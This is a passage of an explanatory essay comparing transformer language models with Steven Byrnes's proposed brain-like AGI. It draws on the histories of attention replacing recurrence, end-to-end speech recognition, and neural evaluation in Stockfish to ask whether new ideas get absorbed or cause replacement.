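# Do new ideas in AI get absorbed into transformer language models, or replace them?

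## What is being compared, and what counts as absorbing an idea?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that could do the broad range of intellectual work people do. There is no agreed test for it. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the non-profit Astera Institute, proposes a demanding standard in *Foom & Doom 1*. He says an AGI should be able to write a business plan, found the company and grow it to a billion dollars of revenue a year without human intervention. The strongest general-purpose AI systems today are large language models, neural networks that learn mainly by predicting text. Nearly all use the transformer, a network design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017.

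Byrnes thinks language models are "the wrong algorithm class" and expects AGI to come from a learning algorithm that works more like the brain's. Others expect any good idea, from neuroscience or anywhere else, to be absorbed into language models. On that view, the first AGI would combine both approaches, so there would be no need to choose between them. How far these positions conflict depends on how much of a language model can change before it stops being one.

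### Inside a transformer

A language model first splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns each token a vector, which in a large model is a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer revises them in two steps.

The attention step moves information between tokens. By multiplying a token's vector with matrices of learned weights, the layer produces three new vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. For the token at position i, it takes the dot product of the query with the key of every token j up to and including i. A function with the name softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one:

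a(i, j) = softmax over j of [ q(i) · k(j) / √d ]

Here d is the length of the key vectors. The output for token i is the weighted sum of the values, Σ a(i, j) v(j). For example, when the network processes "it" in the unfinished sentence "The kettle was empty, so she filled it with", a large weight on "kettle" brings information about the kettle into the vector for "it", where later layers can use it. Real networks run many such computations in parallel in each layer, and most are harder to describe than this one.

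Ordinary attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because it compares every token with every earlier one. A text of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons, which is half a million for 1,000 tokens and five billion for 100,000. To avoid recomputing the keys and values of earlier tokens, the software stores them in a KV cache, which grows with the length of the text.

The feed-forward step handles each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to widen it, applies a simple non-linear function f, and multiplies by a second matrix to return it to its original width: FFN(x) = W₂ f(W₁x).

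Around both steps runs a residual connection, which means that each step adds its result to the vector that came in and does not overwrite it:

x ← x + Attention(x)
x ← x + FFN(x)

(Designers also insert rescaling operations, which these two lines leave out.) The plus sign matters to the dispute because it allows any operation to fit if it accepts a vector of the standard width and returns a correction of the same width. An engineer can put something other than attention into every third layer without redesigning the neighbouring layers, although the whole network needs training again. This design makes the transformer easy to add to, even before considering money or habit.

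### From text predictor to assistant

After the last layer, the network converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose that after "filled it with" it gives "water" a probability of 0.80 and "milk" 0.05. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, so if the training text continues with "water", the loss is −ln 0.80, or about 0.22. If the text continues with "milk", the loss is about 3.0. The training algorithm, gradient descent, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A network that knows nothing about kettles will keep having a higher loss on text like this, even though the training procedure contains no rules about kettles.

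Developers repeat the exercise over an enormous body of text, a phase called pretraining. Byrnes said on the podcast *Doom Debates* in early 2026 that this amounts to tens of thousands of human lifetimes' worth of data.

Pretraining yields a network that continues text, and developers post-train it to make an assistant. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), an article on the news site Transformer, describes how people at first rewarded the answers they liked, and how developers increasingly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where software checks the answers. After post-training, developers freeze the weights.

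A model with frozen weights can still use information from the current conversation. If a user mentions an allergy at the start, the attention step can retrieve it fifty messages later because the words are still in the text that the network processes. The weights don't change, so a new conversation starts without the allergy unless outside software saved a note and adds it to the new text. Lasting improvement requires another training run by the developer. The language-model recipe, then, consists of a transformer, pretraining on text, post-training by feedback and reinforcement learning, and weights that mostly stay fixed after release.

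### What Byrnes means by brain-like AGI

Byrnes told Liron that he studies the possibility that someone will reverse-engineer or reinvent the way human brains get things done in the world. The inventor would not need to simulate neurons or to have studied neuroscience. Temporal difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto worked out in the 1980s, is a precedent. It updates an estimate V of how good a situation is, using the reward r that follows and the estimate V′ of the next situation: V ← V + α(r + γV′ − V), where α sets the speed of learning and γ discounts the future. Nobody realised until years later, according to Transformer, that the brain's dopamine system uses the same algorithm.

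In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the second post of his series on brain-like AGI safety (last revised in January 2026), Byrnes proposes that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, which make up more than 90% of the brain by volume, start with random outputs and become helpful only through learning within the individual's lifetime. In his account, the genome supplies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as learning rates. He also holds that every part of the cortex runs more or less the same algorithm, and that different inputs and training signals lead similar tissue to handle vision in one place and planning in another.

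Neither claim is settled. Byrnes writes that he isn't sure whether his hypothesis is mainstream, and he finds the evidence from newborns hard to interpret. A three-month-old has already had four million waking seconds of practice, and researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues.

The remaining tenth of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, does not learn from scratch. Byrnes calls it the Steering Subsystem. In the series' next post, *Two subsystems*, he says one of its especially important tasks is to send training signals, including reward, to the rest of the brain. In his example, if a squirrel's brainstem rewarded burying nuts and a human's rewarded high social status, two vaguely similar learning algorithms would acquire very different skills. He calls these built-in sources of reward innate drives, and together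 they make up an innate reward function. An explicit goal such as getting out of debt is not an innate drive, because the brainstem has no concept of debt. Such a goal forms when innate drives act on concepts that the cortex has learned.

In Byrnes's model, an estimate of value links reward to behaviour. The striatum learns to guess how good or bad a thought is, and the Steering Subsystem either accepts the guess or overrides it, for instance because of pain or hunger. Good thoughts persist and can control the muscles, while the brain replaces bad ones. Plans are thoughts too, so the brain can plan this way. Someone leaving the house might think of going to the gym, then of going to the café, and choose the better idea before setting off.

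This account of the brain resembles actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning, in which an actor proposes actions, a critic estimates their long-run reward and a world model predicts their consequences. Byrnes makes the same comparison in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished* for the aspects that matter to safety, but adds that the brain's value function has many dimensions and that brain-like AGI would differ from any known algorithm. The brain also keeps learning throughout life, unlike a model whose weights are fixed at release.

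*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in Asterisk, calls Byrnes's two-part division a remarkable synthesis of the literature. This is praise from someone sympathetic to the idea, not experimental evidence, since the essayist had proposed along similar lines in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised cost functions.

Several of these ingredients already exist in ordinary AI. Language models learn, game-playing programs have value functions, and some of them plan. Byrnes acknowledges this and defines brain-like AGI by all the parts together and the way they connect, an architecture he thinks nobody has invented yet. His definition leaves the choice of drives open. Some drives, such as curiosity, may be necessary for intelligence to develop. A developer could omit others, such as the social instincts behind guilt and loyalty, or add one that no animal has, such as a drive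 to increase a company's bank balance.

### The argument for a hybrid

People who call the choice a false one rarely spell out their reasoning, but it seems to go like this:

1. When someone finds a useful new idea in AI, developers tend to add it to the reigning recipe and keep most of the recipe.
2. A principle taken from the brain, if it proved useful, would be one more such idea.
3. So the first AGI will probably be a hybrid, part language model and part brain-like algorithm.

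The claim about what developers tend to do can be checked against the historical record. Byrnes would object to treating the brain's algorithm as one more idea. A developer can add a value function to a language model, but it is much less clear that a developer can add the cortex's learning algorithm, because that algorithm would do the job that gradient descent on text does now. If the parts of the brain's algorithm work only together, a laboratory that borrows one part may gain very little.

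A long history of modest additions to language models does not directly support the conclusion that the result will be a hybrid system. If developers add an idea and keep most of the existing recipe, they end up with a better language model. A hybrid in any interesting sense would draw a substantial share of its ability from both the language model and the brain-derived part. A brain-derived part that contributed that much would be the kind most likely to replace the rest.

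The phrase "false dichotomy" has a second use that is easily confused with this one. Transformer applies it to the possibility that scaled-up language models automate AI research and invent their own successor. That successor might contain no transformer and no text pretraining, so it would be a replacement even though a language model invented it.

### Five levels at which a system can change

"Adding an idea" can mean anything from a new formula inside one layer to a new source of motivation, so it helps to compare the language-model recipe with Byrnes's account of the brain at five separate levels.

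| Level | Language-model recipe | Brain-like system, as Byrnes describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Attention and feed-forward steps | Repeating cortical units whose working nobody yet understands |
| Arrangement of components | A stack of similar layers, with information passing upward | Cortex, striatum and brainstem in loops |
| Training objective | Predict the next token, then earn good ratings and pass automatic checks | Predict sensory input, and earn reward |
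| When learning happens | Before release | Throughout life |
| Where goals come from | Text that people wrote, plus the feedback that developers choose | Innate drives acting on learned concepts |

A change at one level can leave the others unchanged. If an engineer replaces the feed-forward step with a different one, the model still predicts tokens and its weights are still fixed on release. A laboratory could also keep training an unmodified transformer indefinitely, which would change when learning happens but none of the components.

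A model's training objective is easy to confuse with the source of its goals. Pretraining only optimizes a model to predict the next token, but the finished assistant behaves as if it wanted to be polite and finish the task. That behavior comes from the writing it learned from and the preferences of the people who rated its answers. In Byrnes's account, a brain-like AGI's goals would depend on the reward function somebody wrote and on whatever the system happened to learn while pursuing that reward, rather than on human demonstrations.

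The brain-inspired proposals with the most at stake are towards the bottom of the table. Even if the transformer had easily absorbed every component-level idea, we could therefore conclude little about these proposals.

### Telephones, fans and jet engines

Management scholars Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark faced a similar difficulty in *Architectural Innovation* (1990). They objected to sorting innovations into incremental and radical, because some that looked modest had badly hurt established firms. They proposed asking separately whether an innovation overturns the core concept of a component and whether it changes the links between components.

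Their standard example is a maker of ceiling fans. Better blades are an incremental innovation, because neither the concepts nor the links between them change. Central air conditioning is radical, because it introduces compressors and refrigerants and connects everything differently. Henderson and Clark call a portable fan architectural, because it still has a blade, a motor and a control system, but its weight, size and airflow depend on each other in new ways. A modular innovation changes a concept but keeps the links, as when a telephone maker replaces the analogue dial with a digital one and leaves the rest of the telephone much as it was.

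AI engineers use "architecture" more broadly than Henderson and Clark do, for the design of a network in general. They would call a transformer a new architecture if someone replaced its feed-forward step with a mixture-of-experts, a set of sub-networks of which only a few run for each token. In Henderson and Clark's terms, that change is close to the digital dial. A transformer that kept learning from its users every day would be closer to the portable fan. It would contain no new part, but a developer could no longer test one fixed set of weights, approve it and serve the same copy to everybody. A system with all of Byrnes's parts would correspond to air conditioning.

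Henderson and Clark's most useful warning is that some changes look modular but aren't. When the jet engine arrived, established aircraft makers saw that they needed expertise in jet engines, but not how much the new engine would change the way engine and airframe interact. Henderson and Clark count this among the reasons for Boeing's rise. A car maker had a similar problem when it used its traditional methods to design an engine hood in a new, thinner steel. In testing, the hood resonated with the engine. The methods had worked well with the old steel, although nobody quite knew why. Transformer training also relies on a good deal of know-how of this sort, so a laboratory could add a continually learning component and discover only afterwards what the rest of the system had depended on.

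Their main case study, the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon, shows that a technology can keep its position while its leading companies lose theirs, two outcomes that people tend to confuse in AI. The core concepts of optical printing stayed the same from the first machines to the late 1980s, while the smallest printable feature shrank from fifteen or twenty microns to less than half a micron. X-ray and electron-beam alternatives remained largely in the laboratory. Yet the industry went through four waves of architectural innovation, and a newcomer took the lead each time. The transformer could likewise survive while the companies that now dominate it do not, or the reverse.

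The analogy is limited because Henderson and Clark studied firms and what their engineers knew, and an algorithm has no habits to unlearn. They also stress that their distinctions are matters of degree, and that innovations don't fall neatly into four categories.

### Taking one part away

Liron suggested to Byrnes that today's AI was already surprisingly brain-like. Byrnes answered that this mixed up what an AI can do with which algorithms give it those capabilities. He thinks language models get their capabilities primarily from imitating the text they trained on, with caveats about post-training, while brains get theirs from reinforcement learning and planning.

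That suggests testing any mixed system by removing the new part and measuring how well the rest performs, then doing the same with the old part. The results might look like this, with invented scores out of 100.

| Verdict | Whole system | Language model alone | New algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | 80 | 72 | 4 |
| Replacement | 80 | 15 | 76 |
| Hybrid system | 80 | 35 | 40 |
| Both necessary, shares unclear | 80 | 5 | 5 |

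Unreasonable Labs, a start-up that combines language models with explicit symbolic reasoning, says its platform designed a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing when an engineer asked for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light. A journalist at the publication Transformer and her editor gave the same problem to an ordinary language model, Claude Opus 4.8, and got a similar design that looked passable to their admittedly untrained eyes. This was only one task, and scientists had been publishing on butterfly-wing lattices for decades. Still, this rough test makes the right kind of comparison, and it gives little sign that the symbolic part helped.

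At the other end, David Silver, who long led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn from experience without imitating human data. If that succeeded as he intends, his systems would contain no language model to remove.

The test is harder to do properly than it looks from the table. Deleting attention from a trained transformer leaves it producing gibberish, but only because the other parts learned to work with attention, not necessarily because attention supplies all the ability. It is fairer to replace a component with the next-best alternative, retrain with the same computing budget and compare the results. The choice of tasks also matters, since a pretrained network may account for most of the performance on an exam, while the new algorithm may account for most of it on an unfamiliar game.

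The time at which a system is assessed may matter most, because a component that learns throughout its life will contribute almost nothing on its first day. If the pretrained network accounts for nearly everything the system can do at release but little of it after a year of use, the system has gone from absorption to replacement, even though no engineer chose to remove anything.

### How a loose definition settles the question

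None of this helps if the terms are defined too loosely. If "transformer" means any deep network that processes sequences of tokens, then a model without attention is still a transformer, and every new idea that works in such a network counts as an addition. The claim that transformers absorb every new idea would then be true whatever anyone invents.

A loose definition of "brain-like" can also settle the question in advance. Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron in the late 1950s as a brain-inspired algorithm, and today's language models descend from it, so they would already count as brain-like if ancestry were enough. A very strict definition of "transformer" settles the question the other way. The transformer of 2017 was a translation system with two stacks of layers, and most current language models have only one, so by that definition the transformer was replaced years ago.

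It is sensible to first define a transformer language model as one with stacked layers that each have an attention step and a feed-forward step, pretraining on text, post-training, and weights that mostly stay fixed once trained. Some findings would then count against absorption, such as a leading system in which attention had disappeared or become marginal, a leading system not pretrained on text, or a mixed system that kept most of its ability without the pretrained network.

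Some cases will remain borderline, such as a model in which nine in ten layers use a recurrent memory, a fixed-size summary that the network updates token by token, and the rest use attention. One person will say that the transformer absorbed recurrence and another that recurrence replaced the transformer, though they may agree on every fact about the model. It would be more informative to say that most of the model's components changed, while its objective and the origin of its goals stayed the same and its weights remained frozen.

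## When did a hybrid lead to replacement in machine learning?

The attention step in every transformer began as an addition to recurrent networks. Researchers added it to recurrent translation networks in 2014 to help them handle long sentences, and the combination soon became the standard way to translate with neural networks. In 2017 a team at Google kept the attention and removed the recurrence, creating the transformer. Transformers replaced recurrent networks within a few years of 2015, when the evidence had still suggested that recurrent networks were absorbing attention.

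Speech recognition went through a similar change, more slowly. Chess programs also adopted neural networks, but kept the search method they had used for decades.

### Attention as a repair

A recurrent network keeps a running summary of the text, called its hidden state. At word t, it computes the hidden state h(t) = f(x(t), h(t−1)), where x(t) is the vector for the word and f is a small network with learned weights. The most successful version of f was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. An LSTM has learned gates that control how much of the old summary to keep and how much of the new word to add.

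Early neural translation systems used two such networks. An encoder read the English sentence, and a decoder wrote the French translation starting from the encoder's final state. That state was a single vector, the only information the decoder received about the English sentence, and its size was the same regardless of the sentence's length.

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this vector was a bottleneck. They ran an encoder over the sentence in both directions and joined the two hidden states at each word j into one vector h(j). The decoder then wrote each French word i in four steps:

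1. A small neural network a scored every English word against the decoder's previous state s(i−1): e(i, j) = a(s(i−1), h(j)).
2. The softmax function turned the scores into weights α(i, j).
3. The weighted sum c(i) = Σ α(i, j) h(j) collected the relevant part of the English sentence.
4. The decoder computed its next state from c(i), its previous state and the last word it had written, and predicted the next word.

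When the system translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", it gave the largest weight first to "Area", then to "Economic", then to "European". In transformer terms, the decoder's state was the query and the vectors h(j) were both the keys and the values, but recurrent networks still produced all of them.

The researchers tested English-to-French translation with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 based on how many short runs of words it shares with a human one. On 3,003 test sentences, the plain recurrent model scored 17.82 and the model with attention scored 26.75, or 28.45 after longer training. Moses, an older system that assembled translations from a table of phrases, scored 33.30. But the neural models had a vocabulary of only 30,000 words in each language. On sentences without unknown words, the attention model scored slightly higher than Moses,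 36.15 to 35.63, although Moses's training had also included 418 million words of extra text.

The plain model's scores fell steeply as sentences grew longer, while the best attention model's scores held up even on sentences of 50 words or more. One test sentence defined an admitting privilege as a doctor's right to admit patients, "based on his status as a health care worker". The plain model's translation started well but ended with "en fonction de son état de santé", which makes the right depend on the doctor's state of health.

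### Taking the recurrence out

The hybrid kept improving, and by 2017 Google's translation system, a deep stack of LSTM layers with attention, scored 39.92 on the same English-to-French test. The comparison with the earlier 28.45 is rough because the two systems handled rare words differently, but most of the progress since 2014 clearly came while the systems were still recurrent.

Recurrent networks were slow because a computer has to calculate h(48) before h(49), and h(49) before h(50). Graphics processing units (GPUs) are fast because they do a very large number of multiplications at once, and a recurrent network leaves much of that capacity idle. Engineers can process many sentences side by side, but the longer the sentences, the fewer fit in memory.

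Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) removed the recurrence altogether in *Attention Is All You Need*. In their design, the words of a sentence attend to each other, so no recurrent network has to supply the queries, keys and values. Matrix multiplication processes every position in the sentence at once. During training this includes the output, because the correct translation is already available and the network only has to mask later words. The trained system still produces its translation of a new sentence one token at a time.

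Recurrence had also kept track of word order. A weighted sum is the same whatever order its terms are in, so attention alone would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" alike. The original Transformer therefore added to each token's vector a set of sine and cosine values that depend on the token's position.

They compared the two kinds of layer on three counts, for a text of n tokens and vectors of d numbers.

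| | Attention layer | Recurrent layer |
|---|---|---|
| Computation, roughly proportional to | n²d | nd² |
| Steps that must happen one after another | constant | proportional to n |
| Longest route between two positions | constant | proportional to n |

With 50 tokens and vectors of 512 numbers, n²d is about 1.3 million and nd² about 13 million, so an attention layer does roughly a tenth of the work of a recurrent layer. With 5,000 tokens the recurrent layer does less work, which is one reason some recent language models use recurrent layers alongside attention again. The length of the route between two words also matters, because a connection between distant words is harder to learn when the training signal has to pass through many steps.

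The translation results were strong but more mixed than the paper's title suggests. In this table, an ensemble is a group of networks that translate together.

| System | English–German BLEU | Training operations | English–French BLEU | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| LSTM with attention, ensemble | 26.30 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 41.16 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
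| Convolutional network, ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, small | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

In German, the small transformer beat the best ensemble with about a twenty-third of its computation, after twelve hours of training on eight GPUs. In French, it scored below every competing neural model in the table, and only the large transformer beat them all. The large transformer's French score is 41.8 in the paper's abstract and results table but 41.0 in its main text. The lower score would still have beaten all earlier single models, but not the best ensembles. The computation figures are estimates, which the team made by multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and an assumed speed for each type of GPU.

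Convolutional networks, which combine each word with its neighbours, already worked without recurrence, so removing recurrence cannot have been the transformer's only advantage. A convolutional network needs a stack of layers to connect distant words, whereas an attention layer connects them directly.

### Scaling exponents

A lead of two BLEU points doesn't explain why the LSTM almost vanished from language modelling. The LSTM fell further behind as models grew.

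Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, in passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens early in a passage as well as the transformers did, but predicted later tokens less well. As a passage goes on, an LSTM has to fit more text into a summary of fixed size.

Byrnes cites the graph of this comparison in *Foom & Doom 1* to show that the relationship between compute and performance can differ between methods. But the graph plots loss against the number of parameters (learned weights), which is a poor proxy for compute. The same team found that transformers that reuse their weights across layers do slightly better than ordinary ones with the same number of parameters, but slightly worse when both use the same number of operations.

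Better evidence for Byrnes's point came from a group at MIT. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained a modern transformer, a transformer with several post-2017 refinements undone, and an LSTM, each at a range of sizes. They tuned the learning rate separately for each kind. They then fitted the results to a power law:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

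L is the loss, C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and 1.9 is their estimate of the lowest loss any model can reach, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α determines how quickly the loss approaches 1.9 as compute increases. They found A = 86.2 and α = 0.093 for the modern transformer, and A = 39.7 and α = 0.067 for the LSTM.

A difference of 0.026 looks trivial. This is what the two fitted curves give at three training budgets:

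| Training budget (operations) | LSTM loss above the floor | Transformer loss above the floor | Budget a transformer needs to match the LSTM | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 3.36 | 2.80 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7 times |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.12 | 1.47 | 2.0 × 10¹⁷ | 49 times |
| 10²² | 1.33 | 0.78 | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | 340 times |

Each thousandfold increase in the budget multiplies the saving by about seven. If the exponents had been equal, the saving would have been the same at every budget, and a laboratory using LSTMs could have made up for a sevenfold disadvantage by buying more chips. Because the exponents differ, the disadvantage grows as the laboratory buys more chips. Extrapolated to smaller budgets, the curves cross near 10¹³ operations, below which the LSTM would do better, although that is outside the range the researchers fitted.

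They measured a saving of 7.9 times at a loss of 3.4 above the floor and 29 times at 2.5 in their experiments. They estimated a saving of about 77 times for 2017 budgets, close to the 60 times that an earlier study attributed to the same transition. Undoing later refinements to the transformer, including changes to its activation function and position encoding, hardly changed the exponent (0.089 against 0.093).

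Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3,360 between an LSTM and a 2023 transformer at 2023 budgets. The move from LSTM to transformer accounts for a factor of 352, or 72% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. A better balance between model size and amount of training text accounts for another 3.7, and all the other refinements they included, such as mixture-of-experts, contribute about 2.6 together. Most of the ideas on record were absorbed, but this one replacement produced a larger gain than the other improvements combined.

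There are good reasons to doubt the exact figures. The experiments took three days on eight GPUs, and the 2023 estimate extends the curves about five orders of magnitude beyond them. With the curves held fixed at 10¹⁶ operations, the total of 3,360 would fall to 485 if the gap between the exponents were 25% smaller and rise to 35,860 if it were 25% larger. The LSTM had a single layer, which did better than two in the tests, and its training signal ran back only 32 tokens at a time. The researchers left out later LSTM variants on purpose. Transformer settings have been tuned for years, but the researchers found very little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, and they concede that a thorough search might turn up settings that narrow the gap.

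*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier analysis that fitted curves to published results, reached the opposite conclusion, that any change in the exponents over time was small enough to ignore. But it modelled the exponents as changing at a steady rate, which could easily smooth out a single jump in 2017. Controlled experiments seem the better guide, at least to the direction of the effect.

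The LSTM's history only partly supports Byrnes's guess that a brain-like algorithm could reach human level from scratch with a thousandth of the compute that developers used to train language models in 2022. A change of algorithm has reduced compute needs by a similar order of magnitude before. However, the transformer's compute savings over the LSTM were modest in small training runs and became enormous only in large ones, while Byrnes expects enormous savings in a small run.

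The same pattern makes promising replacements hard to spot. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a new algorithm could do worse than the existing one in small experiments but better in large ones, so a researcher without a large budget would have no reason to keep working on it.

### The hardware lottery

Perhaps the transformer won because it happened to suit the chips people already had. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it fits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

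Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at large matrix multiplications, and the field largely gave up on neural networks. Video games then created a market for GPUs, which turned out to be good at this arithmetic. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

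Software can have the same effect. Hooker argues that symbolic AI, which represented knowledge as logical rules, stayed popular for so long partly because the programming languages Lisp and Prolog suited logic and made neural networks awkward to write. Capsule networks, a more recent case, were an attempt to make image recognition cope better with rotated objects. They ran acceptably on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for matrix multiplication.

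Hardware influenced the transformer's design. Bahdanau and colleagues had scored pairs of words with a small neural network. Vaswani and colleagues chose a dot product instead, partly because fast code for matrix multiplication already existed. Once an industry has optimised its chips for transformers, other architectures find it harder to compete, and *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns of neglecting methods such as text diffusion for this reason. Today's recurrent layers face a similar problem. According to Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, the open-source software for running them is so immature that it cancels much of the compute they should save.

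The hardware lottery only partly explains why the LSTM lost to the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues counted operations rather than hours, and an operation counts the same whether it runs in parallel or in sequence. Parallel training therefore explains why transformers finished sooner on a given set of GPUs, but it can't directly explain why they learned more from each operation. It may have contributed indirectly, because researchers put their effort into tuning the design that ran fastest.

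Hooker acknowledges that the general claim is hard to test, because nobody can observe how a failed idea would have done on different machines. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), an essay on the history of language research, points out that researchers can influence what chip makers build. But Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and says that it pays off only if people use it for more than three years. A promising but unproven algorithm is therefore a poor investment for a chip maker.

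### Speech recognition: a slower replacement

For decades, speech recognisers relied on the hidden Markov model (HMM), a statistical model that treats speech as a sequence of unobserved states, each corresponding to a fragment of a sound. The recogniser cuts a recording into slices of about ten milliseconds and searches for the sequence of states that best explains them. It uses p(x|s), the probability of slice x given state s, and the probability of moving from one state to the next. A pronunciation dictionary and a separate model of word sequences then turn the sounds into sentences.

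Engineers used to estimate p(x|s) with mixtures of bell curves. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and co-authors from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM reported that deep neural networks did this job better, often by a wide margin. A network naturally estimates the reverse quantity, p(s|x), the probability of each state given the sound. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

p(x|s) ∝ p(s|x) / p(s)

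With that division, the network fitted into the existing system and the rest of the recogniser could stay the same. In Henderson and Clark's terms, this was close to a modular innovation. Training the network also normally relied on an existing HMM system, which engineers used to label each slice of the training recordings with a state.

The alternative was to train one network to turn sound directly into text. Alex Graves and colleagues published a method for this, connectionist temporal classification, in 2006. The network outputs a letter or a blank for every slice of sound, so many sequences can stand for the same word. With a dash for the blank, "cc-aa-t" and "c-a-tt" both reduce to "cat". The training objective adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that reduce to the correct transcript, so nobody has to label which slice belongs to which letter. Other researchers used the encoder,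 decoder and attention from translation, but gave the encoder sound instead of English words.

Recognisers of this kind, known as end-to-end systems, had overtaken the hybrids in much of the field by about 2020. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, is a transformer with no HMM. HMM hybrids remained in use longest where there was little transcribed speech for training, because the dictionary and the state structure supplied knowledge that a network would otherwise have to learn from data.

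Speech recognition therefore followed the same pattern as translation, but took longer. The scaling result also seems to hold for speech. Gundlach and colleagues cite work from 2021 which found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs at modelling speech sounds. Part of the old method survived in the new one, because connectionist temporal classification adds up all those letter sequences efficiently using essentially the same algorithm that engineers had long used to train HMMs.

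### Chess: the search that stayed

The two main parts of a traditional chess program are a search and an evaluation function. The search explores sequences of moves, skipping those that cannot affect the choice, and the evaluation function scores the position at the end of each sequence. Stockfish, a free program and for years one of the strongest, used a handwritten evaluation function with terms for features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. It examined many millions of positions per second.

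In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish using a deep neural network that had learned from games against itself. The network was slow, so AlphaZero examined far fewer positions than Stockfish and relied on evaluating each one better. It still used search, but a different kind from Stockfish's.

Stockfish's developers could not simply use a network of that size, because their search depends on fast evaluations. In 2020 they adopted an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE), a design that Yu Nasu had invented for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. Its inputs are thousands of yes-or-no statements of the form "the king is here and a knight is there". The first layer adds up one column of weights for each true statement. An ordinary move makes one statement false and another true, so the program subtracts one column and adds another instead of summing some thirty columns again. When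 a king moves, the program has to recompute that side's sum. The later layers are tiny, and the whole network runs on an ordinary processor.

The change made Stockfish much stronger and left its search intact. As in speech recognition, the old system supplied training targets for the new part, because the developers first trained the network to reproduce scores that Stockfish had obtained by searching.

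The first version of Stockfish with a neural network also kept the handwritten evaluation, and used it for positions where one side was far ahead. The developers removed the handwritten evaluation entirely a few years later, in version 16.1 (2024). The combination of two evaluators was therefore temporary, while the combination of search and a neural evaluator has lasted.

### What the lasting hybrid had

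In the hybrids that led to replacement, one part could do the other's job. Recurrence and attention both carry information between words, and attention could do this alone once positional values had restored word order. An end-to-end speech network could learn the timing that the HMM had provided. In Stockfish, the handwritten evaluation and the network both scored positions, and the network was nearly always better. The parts of the lasting hybrid do different jobs. An evaluator judges a position and a search works out what follows from it, so improving one makes the other more useful.

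Whether a hybrid leads to replacement also depends on which part limits the other. Recurrence kept translation networks from using GPUs fully, so removing it had a benefit apart from any gain in accuracy. The HMM tied speech networks to labels from an older system. In chess, developers instead fitted the network to the search, accepting a small network because the search needed fast evaluations. A large network would have required them to change the search, as DeepMind did.

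More compute can shift work from search to the evaluator over time, because a good enough evaluator already accounts for some of what search would find. In 2024, DeepMind researchers showed that a transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations could play chess at about grandmaster level without explicit search. It was still weaker than the best programs that search. Those programs have kept search so far because it turns extra computing time into better moves, much as extra training lowers a transformer's loss.

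In 2014 it was harder to see that attention could replace recurrence, because the two seemed to do different jobs. The recurrent networks built a representation of each word in its context, and attention only chose among the results. Removing either part would not have revealed the overlap. Without attention the translation model still scored 17.82 points, compared with 26.75 with it, so attention looked like a useful addition to a recurrent network. Without recurrence, attention would have had nothing to attend to. Showing that attention could work without recurrence took a new design, which used attention between the words of the same sentence and positional values to keep them in order. It was three years before anyone combined these pieces and trained the result at scale.

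## How were mixture-of-experts and cheaper attention taken in?

Like attention, mixture-of-experts (MoE) started inside a recurrent network, and it moved to the transformer within a few years. More efficient forms of attention came later and changed the transformer's most distinctive component, in one case after the developer had already trained the model. Both are now standard in the largest models with published weights. They are exceptions, since most proposed changes to the transformer have failed in controlled tests.

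### Experts between LSTM layers

In 1991 Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed training several small networks, called experts, together with a gating network that sets how much each expert's output counts for a given input. These networks made up the whole model. In 2013 David Eigen and colleagues suggested using such mixtures as layers inside a deeper network.

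Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, built such a layer for language models. For an input vector x, it computes

y = Σ G(x)ᵢ Eᵢ(x)

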